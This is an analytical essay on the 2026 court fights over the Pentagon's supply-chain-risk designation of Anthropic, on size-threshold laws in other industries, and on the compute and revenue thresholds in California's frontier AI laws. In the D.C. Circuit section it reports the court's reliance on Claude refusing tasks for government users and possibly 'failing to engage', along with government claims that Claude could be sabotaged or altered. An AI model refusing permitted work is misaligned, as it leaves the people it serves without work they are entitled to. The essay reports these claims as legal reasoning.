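Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute, most of it uncontested, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department still granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

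Both sides made the dispute public. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he would designate it a supply-chain risk unless it accepted his terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The formal designation papers followed on 3 March.

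Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Lin blocked the government's measures in March, while the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation it was reviewing. In *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, Calvert (2026) thought the separate statutes and courts partly explained why these early rulings differed.

### The evidence that persuaded Judge Lin

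On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. A company making this claim must show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If the company shows all three, the mixed-motive test requires the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive, not merely that it could have.

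Lin relied first on what officials said at the time. In the announcements themselves, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Lin contrasted this with an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit excused hostile remarks in a sheet of talking points because the accompanying executive order contained no such language and had a legitimate basis in national security. A senator's unfriendly interview about an AI bill would be closer to the talking points than to Hegseth's post.

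She also relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. In explaining why the company had become a security risk, Michael complained that it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memo is very direct evidence of motive because an official gave the company's criticism of the government as a reason for the decision.

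The statements are less one-sided than Lin's reading of them. She took the accusation that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military to mean public pressure. But Trump's next words were about forcing the department to obey the company's terms of service, and Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to the models in his post. Michael listed four things that had raised the risk, with the press third, after the contract terms and a supposed demand to approve military operations. These documents are good evidence both that the criticism mattered to officials and that they were angry about the contract.

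Lin then compared the government's conduct with its stated fear that Anthropic might sabotage Claude. Three days before the announcement, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model.

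The government's explanation also changed. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. The company replied that it has no access to a model once the military has installed it. A week later, Michael wrote only about the risk from updates, and the government's lawyers eventually said real-time access was not the department's true concern.

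This mismatch is strong evidence that officials did not believe the sabotage story, but weaker evidence of their real reason. Hegseth might have threatened both compulsion and exclusion simply to win a better contract, which would make the real reason commercial. Lin had to rely on the statements and the timing to conclude that it was retaliation.

The breadth of the measures helped her do so. If the department disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. Instead, Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to defence. The government conceded that no statute gave him that power. Lin saw the ban as an attempt to make a public example of Anthropic, which is hostility as defined earlier.

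The skipped steps were also part of the evidence. The statute in her case requires the secretary to decide in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters that discussed no alternatives. The department's own rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was still negotiating the contract. He explained that a reorganisation had given his office the job, but nobody had changed the rule.

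The order of events made these lapses look worse. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, and Michael's memo is dated the following Monday. Every document the government offered to support the designation was dated after the announcement, except one contractor's report, which came after Hegseth's ultimatum. In the TikTok case, by contrast, the House committee had published its reasons before members voted. Reasons recorded before a decision may still be insincere, but nobody can have invented them afterward to defend it.

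Skipped procedure alone is poor evidence of hostility, because officials also cut corners when they are careless or in a hurry. Nine days before Lin ruled, the appeals court in Washington found that the government had labelled Hesai a Chinese military company without first giving it a proper hearing. Lin noted that the court had found only procedural errors, so it sent the matter back without cancelling the label. She cancelled Anthropic's designation because she had found it was also wrong in substance.

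The government's best answer was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms in private. Lin rejected this for several reasons. Anthropic had imposed the same restrictions for two years without anyone calling it a risk, and the risk first came up after the dispute became public. The government's lawyers also said the department feared secret tampering whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the terms would not have spared Anthropic the designation. The two-year history is less decisive than it looks, because for most of that time the department had not asked Anthropic to drop the restrictions. By February 2026, both the refusal and the publicity were new.

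### The D.C. Circuit's opposite conclusion

On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The judges had to decide whether the statute required Anthropic to have a bad motive, and whether the government had one.

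The courts answered the question about Anthropic by reading the statutes before them. Judge Lin's statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system, while the D.C. Circuit's covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The D.C. Circuit majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good reasons or bad. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, quotes the majority's view that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, objects that this reading turns an ordinary licence term into a security threat.

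On this reading, the department needed only a reasonable worry that Claude would not follow instructions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority pointed to tasks Claude had refused for government users, and to Anthropic's ability to enforce its restrictions through training. A defence system that depended on Claude might therefore "fail to engage". The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive by Anthropic, according to the National Law Review, but that finding did not help the company under the broader statute.

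The free speech claim depended on the government's motive. The majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and suffered real harm, but found "no causal connection" between the two, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In the majority's view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing the "all lawful uses" term. The department had tolerated years of the company's advocacy and kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. In April, the same three judges had already described the refusal as the "impetus" for the designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

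Under the mixed-motive test, which the government failed in California, a court considers what the department would have done without an improper reason. If speech played no part, there was no improper reason, so the test was not needed in Washington.

Henderson disagreed only about the statute. She thought "manipulate" should mean deceptive and subversive acts, like the sabotage mentioned beside it. Otherwise, she wrote, a contractor would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Her dissent did not address the retaliation claim, so it does not support that claim.

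| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| What the statute requires | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Negotiations that continued after the criticism | Officials would deal with Anthropic in private while punishing it in public | Officials did not hold the criticism against Anthropic |
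| No hearing beforehand | A violation, since the government had shown no urgency | Acceptable, since the department had to act quickly |
| Measures under review | The designation, the ban across all agencies and the order to contractors | The exclusion under the second statute |

### Why the same events supported both rulings

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest. The D.C. Circuit mostly reviewed the military's decision to remove a product from its own systems, and a dispute over contract terms is a plausible reason for that. The dispute is a much worse explanation for barring a contractor from using Claude in a customer service chatbot, or for a ban at agencies with no military role. The further a measure goes beyond what its stated reason calls for, the more plausible another reason becomes.

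The courts contradict each other on what caused the designation itself. Michael's memo is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the finding of no causal connection, because he treated statements to the press as part of the risk. The majority's best evidence is the department's long tolerance of Anthropic's advocacy. But Amodei's earlier essays were about AI policy in general, whereas his statement of 26 February rejected a demand from Hegseth two days after their meeting. An official who ignored the essays might still resent the statement. The evidence in Lin's order better supports her view that criticism was one substantial reason for the designation than the view that it was not a reason. It is less clear that the department would have kept Anthropic as a supplier if the company had refused quietly.

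The best test would be how the government treated a company that had refused the same terms without any publicity. OpenAI's treatment doesn't separate the effect of refusing from the effect of criticising, because OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the announcement, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

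The courts also differed in how much they trusted the government. Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but found nothing specific to defer to. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the secretary's judgment during a war with Iran that began within days of the dispute. It thought he could reasonably prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of each system that used Claude. A state defending a frontier safety law could not claim wartime urgency, but it could ask judges to respect its predictions about a new danger.

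Further rulings may follow in both cases. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) report that Lin entered final judgment and cancelled the designation before her, and Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. The petition was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Such petitions rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling.

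## Size thresholds in other industries that fell on a few firms

A legislature that wants to target one company without naming it can set a size threshold that only that company exceeds. In disputes over wine, health insurance, petrol stations, fast food, online advertising and supermarkets, judges and trade officials have had to distinguish such laws from ordinary regulation of large companies.

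| Law | Where the line fell | Whom it burdened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts wine law | 30,000 gallons of grape wine a year | 637 wineries, none in Massachusetts | Struck down for favouring local wineries |
| Maryland health spending law | 10,000 employees in the state | In practice, Wal-Mart | Struck down for conflicting with a federal law on employee benefits |
| Maryland petrol station law | No number; any producer or refiner of petroleum | Oil companies, nearly all from other states | Upheld |
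| Seattle minimum wage | 500 employees, counted across a whole franchise network | Local owners of chain outlets | Court refused to block it |
| French digital services tax | €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France | Mostly American companies | US trade officials found discrimination and proposed tariffs |
| Hungarian tax on shops | Rates rising to 2.5% above 100 billion forints of turnover | Mostly foreign-owned chains | Upheld |

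The disputes over wine, petrol and wages were Commerce Clause cases, so the judges were looking for local favouritism rather than hostility to a company. But they had to look for a hidden aim behind neutral wording, and the same kinds of evidence exist for other laws.

### Thirty thousand gallons

Massachusetts, like most states, makes wineries sell to wholesalers, who supply shops and restaurants. Until 2005 it let only its own wineries combine this with other ways of selling. After a court struck that rule down, the legislature passed a new one in 2006 that did not mention a winery's location. A winery making 30,000 gallons or less of grape wine a year could use wholesalers, sell directly to shops and restaurants, and ship to customers' homes. A larger winery had to choose between wholesalers and home delivery, and could not sell directly to shops.

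A Massachusetts law put tighter limits on how wineries making more than 30,000 gallons a year could sell wine in the state. None of the 31 wineries in Massachusetts was that large, and the largest made 24,000 gallons. The 637 wineries above the threshold made 98 per cent of the country's wine. In *Family Winemakers of California v. Jenkins* (2010), Chief Judge Lynch wrote for a federal appeals court that the law was discriminatory in both effect and purpose.

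Massachusetts replied that most of the country's 4,713 small wineries were in other states, so out-of-state wineries gained most. Lynch answered that more than a third of them made less than a gallon a year. Of the rest, only 26 from other states had taken out the new licence, compared with 27 of the 31 in Massachusetts.

The state also said the cap identified wineries that had trouble finding a wholesaler. But only the 50 to 100 largest wineries in the country could reliably find one, so more than 500 of the "large" wineries had the same trouble. The wine industry calls a winery small if it makes up to 120,000 gallons, and federal tax law uses 250,000. No other state treated 30,000 gallons as significant, and Massachusetts itself had used different thresholds when it set licence fees by size. Lynch stressed that a state need not copy anyone's definition, but she objected that this number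 matched only the size of the local wineries.

The most revealing evidence was an amendment that made the cap count only grape wine. The state's largest winery made at least half its wine from apples and was approaching the cap. Its senator warned colleagues against rules that might "take away the advantage that the winery would have". The legislature adopted the change soon afterwards, and the state never offered another explanation for it. The bill's sponsor had also said that it gave "an inherent advantage indirectly to the local wineries". Lynch treated such remarks as evidence, though not as proof of what the whole legislature intended. Even without them, the apple wine exception would have been hard to explain.

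Governor Mitt Romney had proposed letting every winery use all three ways of selling, with a limit on how much each could ship to consumers. The legislature rejected this and overrode his veto. Under the Commerce Clause, a state that discriminates must show that no neutral rule would have served its purpose, and Massachusetts made little effort to show this.

### Ten thousand employees

In January 2006, Maryland required every employer with at least 10,000 workers in the state to spend 8 per cent of its payroll on health insurance or pay the state the difference. Four employers were that large. The majority in the Fourth Circuit's *Retail Industry Leaders Association v. Fielder* (2007) described how three of them avoided having to pay the state.

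- Johns Hopkins University, as a nonprofit, had to spend only 6 per cent, which it already did.
- Giant Food, a supermarket chain with unionised workers, already spent more than 8 per cent. It lobbied for the bill.
- Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, would have had to spend more under an earlier version. An amendment then let employers leave out any pay above the state's median household income when they added up their payroll.

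To illustrate the amendment with invented figures, suppose a contractor pays 10,000 people $120,000 each and spends $70 million on their health insurance. The requirement, 8 per cent of its $1.2 billion payroll, is $96 million, so the contractor falls short. If only the first $60,000 of each salary counts, the requirement drops to $48 million and the contractor meets it. The change would not help Wal-Mart, whose full-time workers earned about $1,200 a month on average, according to a newspaper report cited by the legislature's analysts.

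That left Wal-Mart, which had about 16,000 workers in Maryland and spent 7 to 8 per cent. Apart from a comparison with Costco, the analysts' report on the bill examined only Wal-Mart's benefits practices. The majority concluded that the legislature knew the law applied only to Wal-Mart and intended that result.

The appeals court struck down Maryland's law under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, a federal statute that lets a national employer run its benefits under one set of rules. The law would have met the same obstacle even if it had put the same duty on every employer in Maryland. The trial court had rejected an equal protection claim because the law's distinctions were not irrational, and the appeals court did not rule on that claim. The evidence about Wal-Mart helped to show that the law aimed to change an employer's health spending and not to raise money. This mattered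 because federal courts usually cannot block a state tax.

Judge M. Blane Michael dissented, saying that nothing in the law showed an intent to restrict it to Wal-Mart, but that is hard to accept given the amendment for Northrop Grumman. He was more persuasive about why a legislature might single Wal-Mart out. Maryland was struggling to pay for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and Wal-Mart had admitted in an internal memo that 27 per cent of its workers' children were on it. Concern about Medicaid could also explain the amendment innocently, because well-paid engineers rarely need the programme. Maryland tailored its law to one company and wanted that company to pay more, but it had a public reason for doing so.

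Giant Food's lobbying fits the theory that a company can profit by raising a rival's costs, but the behaviour of Wal-Mart's other rivals does not. Target, Best Buy and IKEA had seats on the board of the trade association that challenged the law, and the board voted unanimously to sue. They may have feared that the next such law would apply to them, since other states and counties were considering or adopting similar ones.

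### An uneven burden and hostile emails

Maryland's earlier law on petrol stations applied to companies based on their type of business. During the oil shortage of 1973, dealers complained that they were not getting a fair share of petrol. A state survey found that refiners had favoured the stations they ran themselves. The legislature barred any company that produced or refined petroleum from running a station. Maryland had no refineries, so the burden fell almost entirely on companies from elsewhere.

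The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland (1978). Companies from other states that sold petrol without refining it, such as Sears, could still compete with local dealers on equal terms. The Court said the Commerce Clause protects "the interstate market, not particular interstate firms".

Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting in part, thought the figures proved discrimination. Local dealers ran 3,547 of Maryland's 3,780 stations. Of the companies the law shut out, 95 per cent came from other states, and the only local one ran two stations. The state had also repeatedly conceded that it meant to protect independent dealers from the refiners' "control and dominance".

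Lynch distinguished the Massachusetts wine law from the Maryland law in *Exxon* by saying that *Exxon* concerned a market with no local businesses to benefit. That is true of refining, but thousands of local dealers stood to gain from Maryland's ban. The better distinction is that Maryland's line fitted its purpose more closely. Maryland had evidence that refiners favoured their own stations, and it barred exactly the companies that could do so, while Massachusetts had no comparable reason for setting its threshold at 30,000 gallons.

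Seattle's 2014 minimum wage law required large employers to pay $15 an hour by 2017 and small ones to do so by 2021, with the line between them at 500 employees. Franchise owners had to count everyone in the chain's national network, so a franchised sandwich shop with ten workers could be a large employer. In 2017 it would owe $15 an hour, while a small independent shop could pay $11.

The owners' trade association had emails that seemed to reveal the motive. Nick Hanauer, a member of the mayor's advisory committee on wages, had called national chains "economically extractive, civically corrosive" and bad for local culture. One of the mayor's staff had written that "if we lose franchises in Seattle, I won't be sad". The association also showed that 96.3 per cent of the city's franchise owners had contracts with out-of-state companies.

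Judge Hawkins (2015), in *International Franchise Association, Inc. v. City of Seattle*, refused to block the law. Hanauer was one of 24 members of a committee that had debated the franchise rule without recommending it. He sent the emails after the mayor had announced the committee's proposal, so he was writing as an advocate. One staff member's remark could not explain the city council's unanimous vote. The law's findings said that small businesses would struggle with higher wages, and the council could believe that an outlet backed by a national chain would struggle less. The 96.3 per cent figure described the owners' contracts, but the owners who paid the wages were local.

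Hawkins accepted that the emails were persuasive evidence of Hanauer's own views, but he gave them little weight, partly because they showed dislike of chains rather than of outsiders. That difference matters less to someone asking whether the rule was aimed at McDonald's and Subway, who would still need evidence connecting Hanauer to the mayor's office, which drafted the rule.

The decision addressed only whether to suspend the law while the case continued. The Supreme Court declined to review it in May 2016, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *International Franchise Association, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2016).

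In Florida, a different appeals court had struck down a town's restrictions on chain restaurants and shops. Hawkins noted that Seattle had raised some businesses' costs without keeping any out of the market. That distinction does not explain every result, since Maryland barred refiners from running petrol stations and won in court. Hawkins acknowledged that the decisions on chains are hard to reconcile.

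### The French and Hungarian taxes

In July 2019, France imposed a 3 per cent tax on revenue from targeted online advertising and from digital services such as marketplaces for other sellers' goods. A company owed it only if those services earned at least €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France. The United States Trade Representative investigated, and the resulting *Report on France's Digital Services Tax* (2019) argued that the tax deliberately targeted American companies.

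The report relied first on officials' statements. The finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, and others repeatedly called the measure the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, and a government web page announcing it displayed the four companies' logos. This is strong evidence that officials knew in advance which companies the tax would affect, but weaker evidence of hostility, since Le Maire said the thresholds were meant to avoid slowing down start-ups.

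USTR also found that eight of the nine corporate groups that would pay the advertising part of the tax were American. Of the 21 groups that would pay the other part, 12 were American and none was French. The second count is less one-sided because the other nine groups came from neither country.

A change in what counted towards the threshold is more suspicious. France had based its law on a European Union proposal that compared a company's total revenue with a global threshold, but the French version counted only revenue from the taxed services. A French retailer that sold €10 billion of its own goods and earned €200 million by hosting other sellers would be far above the €750 million threshold under the European method, but the French method would count only the €200 million. USTR found that many French companies would probably have owed the European tax, and that France had not publicly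 explained the change. The change could still have an innocent explanation, because a tax on digital services might reasonably measure a company by its digital services.

USTR determined that the tax was "intended to, and by its structure and operation does, discriminate" (quoted by the law firm White & Case), and listed the revenue thresholds among its reasons. USTR was ruling on its own accusation, and it represented the country whose companies would pay the most. It proposed duties of up to 100 per cent on French goods worth about $2.4 billion (Reed Smith, 2019).

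The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view of a similar pattern in Hungary in *Tesco-Global Áruházak Zrt. v Nemzeti Adó- és Vámhivatal Fellebbviteli Igazgatósága* (2020), which concerned a tax on shops' yearly turnover. The rate was zero on the first 500 million forints, 0.1 per cent up to 30 billion, 0.4 per cent up to 100 billion and 2.5 per cent above that. Tesco, part of a British group, had the highest turnover of any retail chain in the country. It complained that the companies in the lower bands were all Hungarian-owned and worked in franchise systems, while all but one of those in the top band had foreign links.

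A rule about which businesses to count together can shift a burden as much as the size threshold itself. A single company with a turnover of 200 billion forints would owe about 2.8 billion in tax. If 200 separately owned shops shared a brand and each had a turnover of 1 billion forints, they would owe 100 million in total, about one twenty-eighth as much. Seattle did the opposite and counted a whole franchise network as one employer.

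The Court upheld the tax, as well as a similar one on telephone companies in *Vodafone Magyarország* (2020). It treated turnover as a neutral criterion that reflects ability to pay. According to the Vodafone ruling, as reproduced by VATupdate (2020), EU law allows such a tax to fall mainly on foreign-owned companies if this happens because they have the highest turnover. Hungary's lawmakers may still have had foreign companies in mind.

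### Signs of a tailored threshold

Only the Massachusetts law lost in court because of its aim, so any list of warning signs must rely heavily on that case. The list excludes a lopsided burden because the laws that survived also imposed one. A reader can look for the following signs in any threshold, including one based on computation or revenue in an AI law.

- The number fits particular firms better than it fits the problem. Massachusetts' cap sat just above its largest winery and far below every common definition of a small one. It helps to know what lines other laws and the industry use, and which firms are just on either side.
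- An exemption or counting rule rescues an identifiable firm, and the law's stated aim cannot explain it. The apple wine exception is the clearest example. Maryland's amendment for Northrop Grumman is a weaker one, because highly paid workers rarely need Medicaid.
- The line moved after lawmakers learned who was on which side of it. In both Massachusetts and Maryland, an amendment took out a firm that the earlier text would have covered or soon might have.
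- Lawmakers rejected a neutral rule that would have achieved what they said they wanted, as Massachusetts did with Romney's proposal.
- People with a hand in the provision described the advantage or the burden as its point before the vote. A sponsor's speech to the legislature counts for much more than an email from an adviser whose committee never recommended the rule.

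## What the thresholds in AI safety laws show about who was meant

The Massachusetts wine cap looked tailored because 30,000 gallons matched nothing except the size of the local wineries. Similarly, a frontier AI law's threshold of 10^26 operations, $100 million in training cost or $500 million in revenue is evidence of tailoring if it fits a few developers better than it fits any public reason. Checking this takes some arithmetic and a list of the developers above and below each threshold when legislators set it.

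### What 10^26 operations cost

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training frontier models in 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. In practice chips run at less than half that speed, largely because of delays in moving data, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption.

- 10^26 operations ÷ 4 × 10^14 operations a second = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
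- 69 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = about $140 million.

A company that wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 32,000 chips.

Real training runs suggest that the assumed speed is slightly high. Meta reported 30.8 million H100-hours for the largest Llama 3.1, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 81 million hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million hours on a similar chip for V3, the model from which it built R1. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so 10^26 would take 85 million hours at that rate. At $2 an hour, reaching the threshold would cost $160 million to $170 million.

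The hourly price is less certain than the speed. One estimate of the cost for mid-2024 was $70 million, while supporters of SB 1047 used roughly $100 million. Over 69 million hours, that is about $1 and $1.44 an hour, so the hourly price alone could explain the difference between the two totals. None of these figures includes salaries, data or failed experiments.

An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and SB 53 counts both equally. So a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit precision could reach the threshold of 10^26 operations at about half the cost.

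### How SB 1047's two lines moved apart

As amended, SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing when training began. Which test is stricter depends on the hourly price of renting a chip.

| Price of a chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Where SB 1047's coverage would begin |
|---|---|---|
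| $4 | $278 million | 10^26 operations |
| $2 | $139 million | 10^26 operations |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 operations |
| $1 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 operations |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 operations |

At prices above $1.44, every run of more than 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so the cost test excludes no models. Below that price, the cost test determines which models the bill covers. Prices in 2024 were close enough to $1.44 that the cost test made little difference at first. That counts against tailoring, because a legislator who wanted to cover or exempt a particular firm in 2024 would have needed a test that changed which models were covered that year.

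SB 53 replaced training cost with revenue, which does not depend on chip prices, so its coverage changes in the opposite direction. If the price of a computing operation halved every two years, a run that cost $139 million in 2024 would cost $35 million in 2028, and smaller companies would start to owe the law's lighter duties.

### Which developers each line covered

The table lists developers that outsiders knew or estimated to be above each line. It cannot include secret training runs.

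| Line | At drafting | At signing or veto | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: 10^26 operations, later also $100 million in training cost | None known (early 2024) | None known (September 2024) | Never became law |
| SB 53 in mid-2025: 10^26 operations, then also $100 million in revenue | OpenAI and xAI | The legislature raised the revenue line before passage | Replaced |
| SB 53 as enacted: 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | OpenAI and xAI | OpenAI and xAI, with others expected soon | OpenAI and xAI; probably Anthropic; Google and Meta uncertain |

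New York and Illinois adopted California's final pair of lines, so the last entry applies to their laws as well.

In summer 2025, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to meet both of SB 53's tests. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported in October that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26, including recent ones from those two companies. That is consistent with the count of two developers, because the analysts were counting models.

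Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states both that no current model met the law's threshold and that the law covered five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These claims are hard to reconcile because, under the statute, a company must be a frontier developer to be a large frontier developer. Brookings appears to have treated revenue above $500 million as a separate way of coming under the law.

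SB 53 can cover a company before it has finished a model, because the law applies to a developer that has "initiated the training" of one and intends to pass 10^26 operations. But Brookings places that threshold "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs, so by its account no company is covered this way.

That greatly overstates the gap. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and an estimate that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. On those figures, training GPT-4 took about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold was only about four times the compute used for a model already on sale in 2023.

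Some disagreement is unavoidable because most developers don't disclose how much computation they use to train a model. Outsiders commonly estimate it by multiplying together six, the number of weights the model uses at a time, and the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training, but they often have to guess the last two numbers.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, at first guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models used 650 billion weights at a time and 120 tokens per weight. Those guesses give 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. After Anthropic released new information in December 2026, he thought 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight more likely, which gives about 7 × 10^25. Cutting one guess by less than a third and the other by half moved the estimate below the threshold. A developer's absence from a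 public list is therefore weak evidence that the law does not cover it.

### Earlier use of the number

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told developers to report to the government on models that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. California's SB 53 repeats the phrase. The number was already public when Senator Wiener introduced the state's earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024.

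No developer was known to have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model when the 2023 executive order on AI was issued or when Wiener introduced SB 1047, so legislators could not have chosen that number to fit companies already above it. They could guess which companies would pass it first, but that would show only that they foresaw whom the law would cover.

The check is less decisive for SB 53. By mid-2025 OpenAI and xAI had passed the 10^26 threshold, and President Trump had revoked Biden's order. The EU's established threshold of 10^25 would have covered more developers, so someone who wanted to burden only OpenAI and xAI could have kept 10^26 to leave the others out. The simpler explanation is that Wiener kept the number from his previous bill, though the number alone is not proof. Biden's order contained no $500 million revenue test, so the reason for that figure has to come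 from the drafting record.

### Moving the line

The exact number in a threshold is more suspicious if a small change to it would add or remove one particular company. The following figures are approximate, and two of them are Nesov's guesses.

| Model | Training operations | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | One-thirtieth |
| GPT-4 | 2.7 × 10^25 | About a quarter |
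| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8 × 10^25 | Almost two-fifths |
| Claude Opus 4 series, revised guess | 7 × 10^25 | About seven-tenths |
| Claude Fable 5.0, guess | 3 × 10^26 | Three times |

A threshold half as high, 5 × 10^25, would have covered the Opus 4 models, if the revised guess is right, but not Llama 3.1. This looks bad for SB 53, because its threshold may have been just above the compute used to train the main models of the company that endorsed it. Massachusetts' wine cap was also just above the production of the largest local winery.

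But the Massachusetts legislators could find out how much wine local wineries made, whereas Californian legislators had only outside estimates of Anthropic's computation, unless the company told them more in private. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, now says that outsiders generally overestimated the computation used to train Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. A legislator who relied on an estimate like Nesov's would have expected the law to cover Anthropic.

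Doubling the threshold to 2 × 10^26 might have exempted a developer whose largest model was just above 10^26, but public estimates are too rough to identify one with confidence. Raising it tenfold, to 10^27, would probably have meant that the law covered no developers in 2025. According to Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a training run of that size would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work.

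A threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, would have covered GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and the Opus 4 models, but not DeepSeek-V3. It would have applied to Meta and Anthropic as well as OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic has asked for this change since June 2026, according to IT之家. McCandlish, of Anthropic, expects the lower threshold to affect his company more than most other developers because he believes it trains its models more efficiently.

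In October, David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill that set a threshold of 10^25 operations. He described the bill as written by Anthropic and argued that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is partly right, because at $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise, and the price will probably fall. A revenue threshold would address most of the problem. McCandlish described Anthropic's proposal as one for large developers.

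### Entering and leaving the class

Unlike the Murdoch clause, SB 53 can cover newcomers, and many companies could obtain the chips to train a large enough model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. The 32,000 chips needed to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days are 0.2 per cent of the worldwide total. Google and Meta also had large shares, so access to chips alone would not have limited the class of covered companies to two.

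Leaving the frontier developer category is harder because the definition has no end date. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a company that trained one in 2025 and only smaller models afterwards would still qualify in 2030. But the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales fell below $500 million could move to the lighter duties.

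In practice, this does little to burden the companies that crossed the threshold first, because most duties apply to particular frontier models. A developer that no longer used or released one would have nothing new to report.

The legislature can also change which companies the law covers. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), still lists which companies to cover among the choices California must make in carrying out the law. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state safety standards that all AI companies would have to follow. If the legislature adopted them without a size threshold, the standards would also apply to companies far from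 the frontier.

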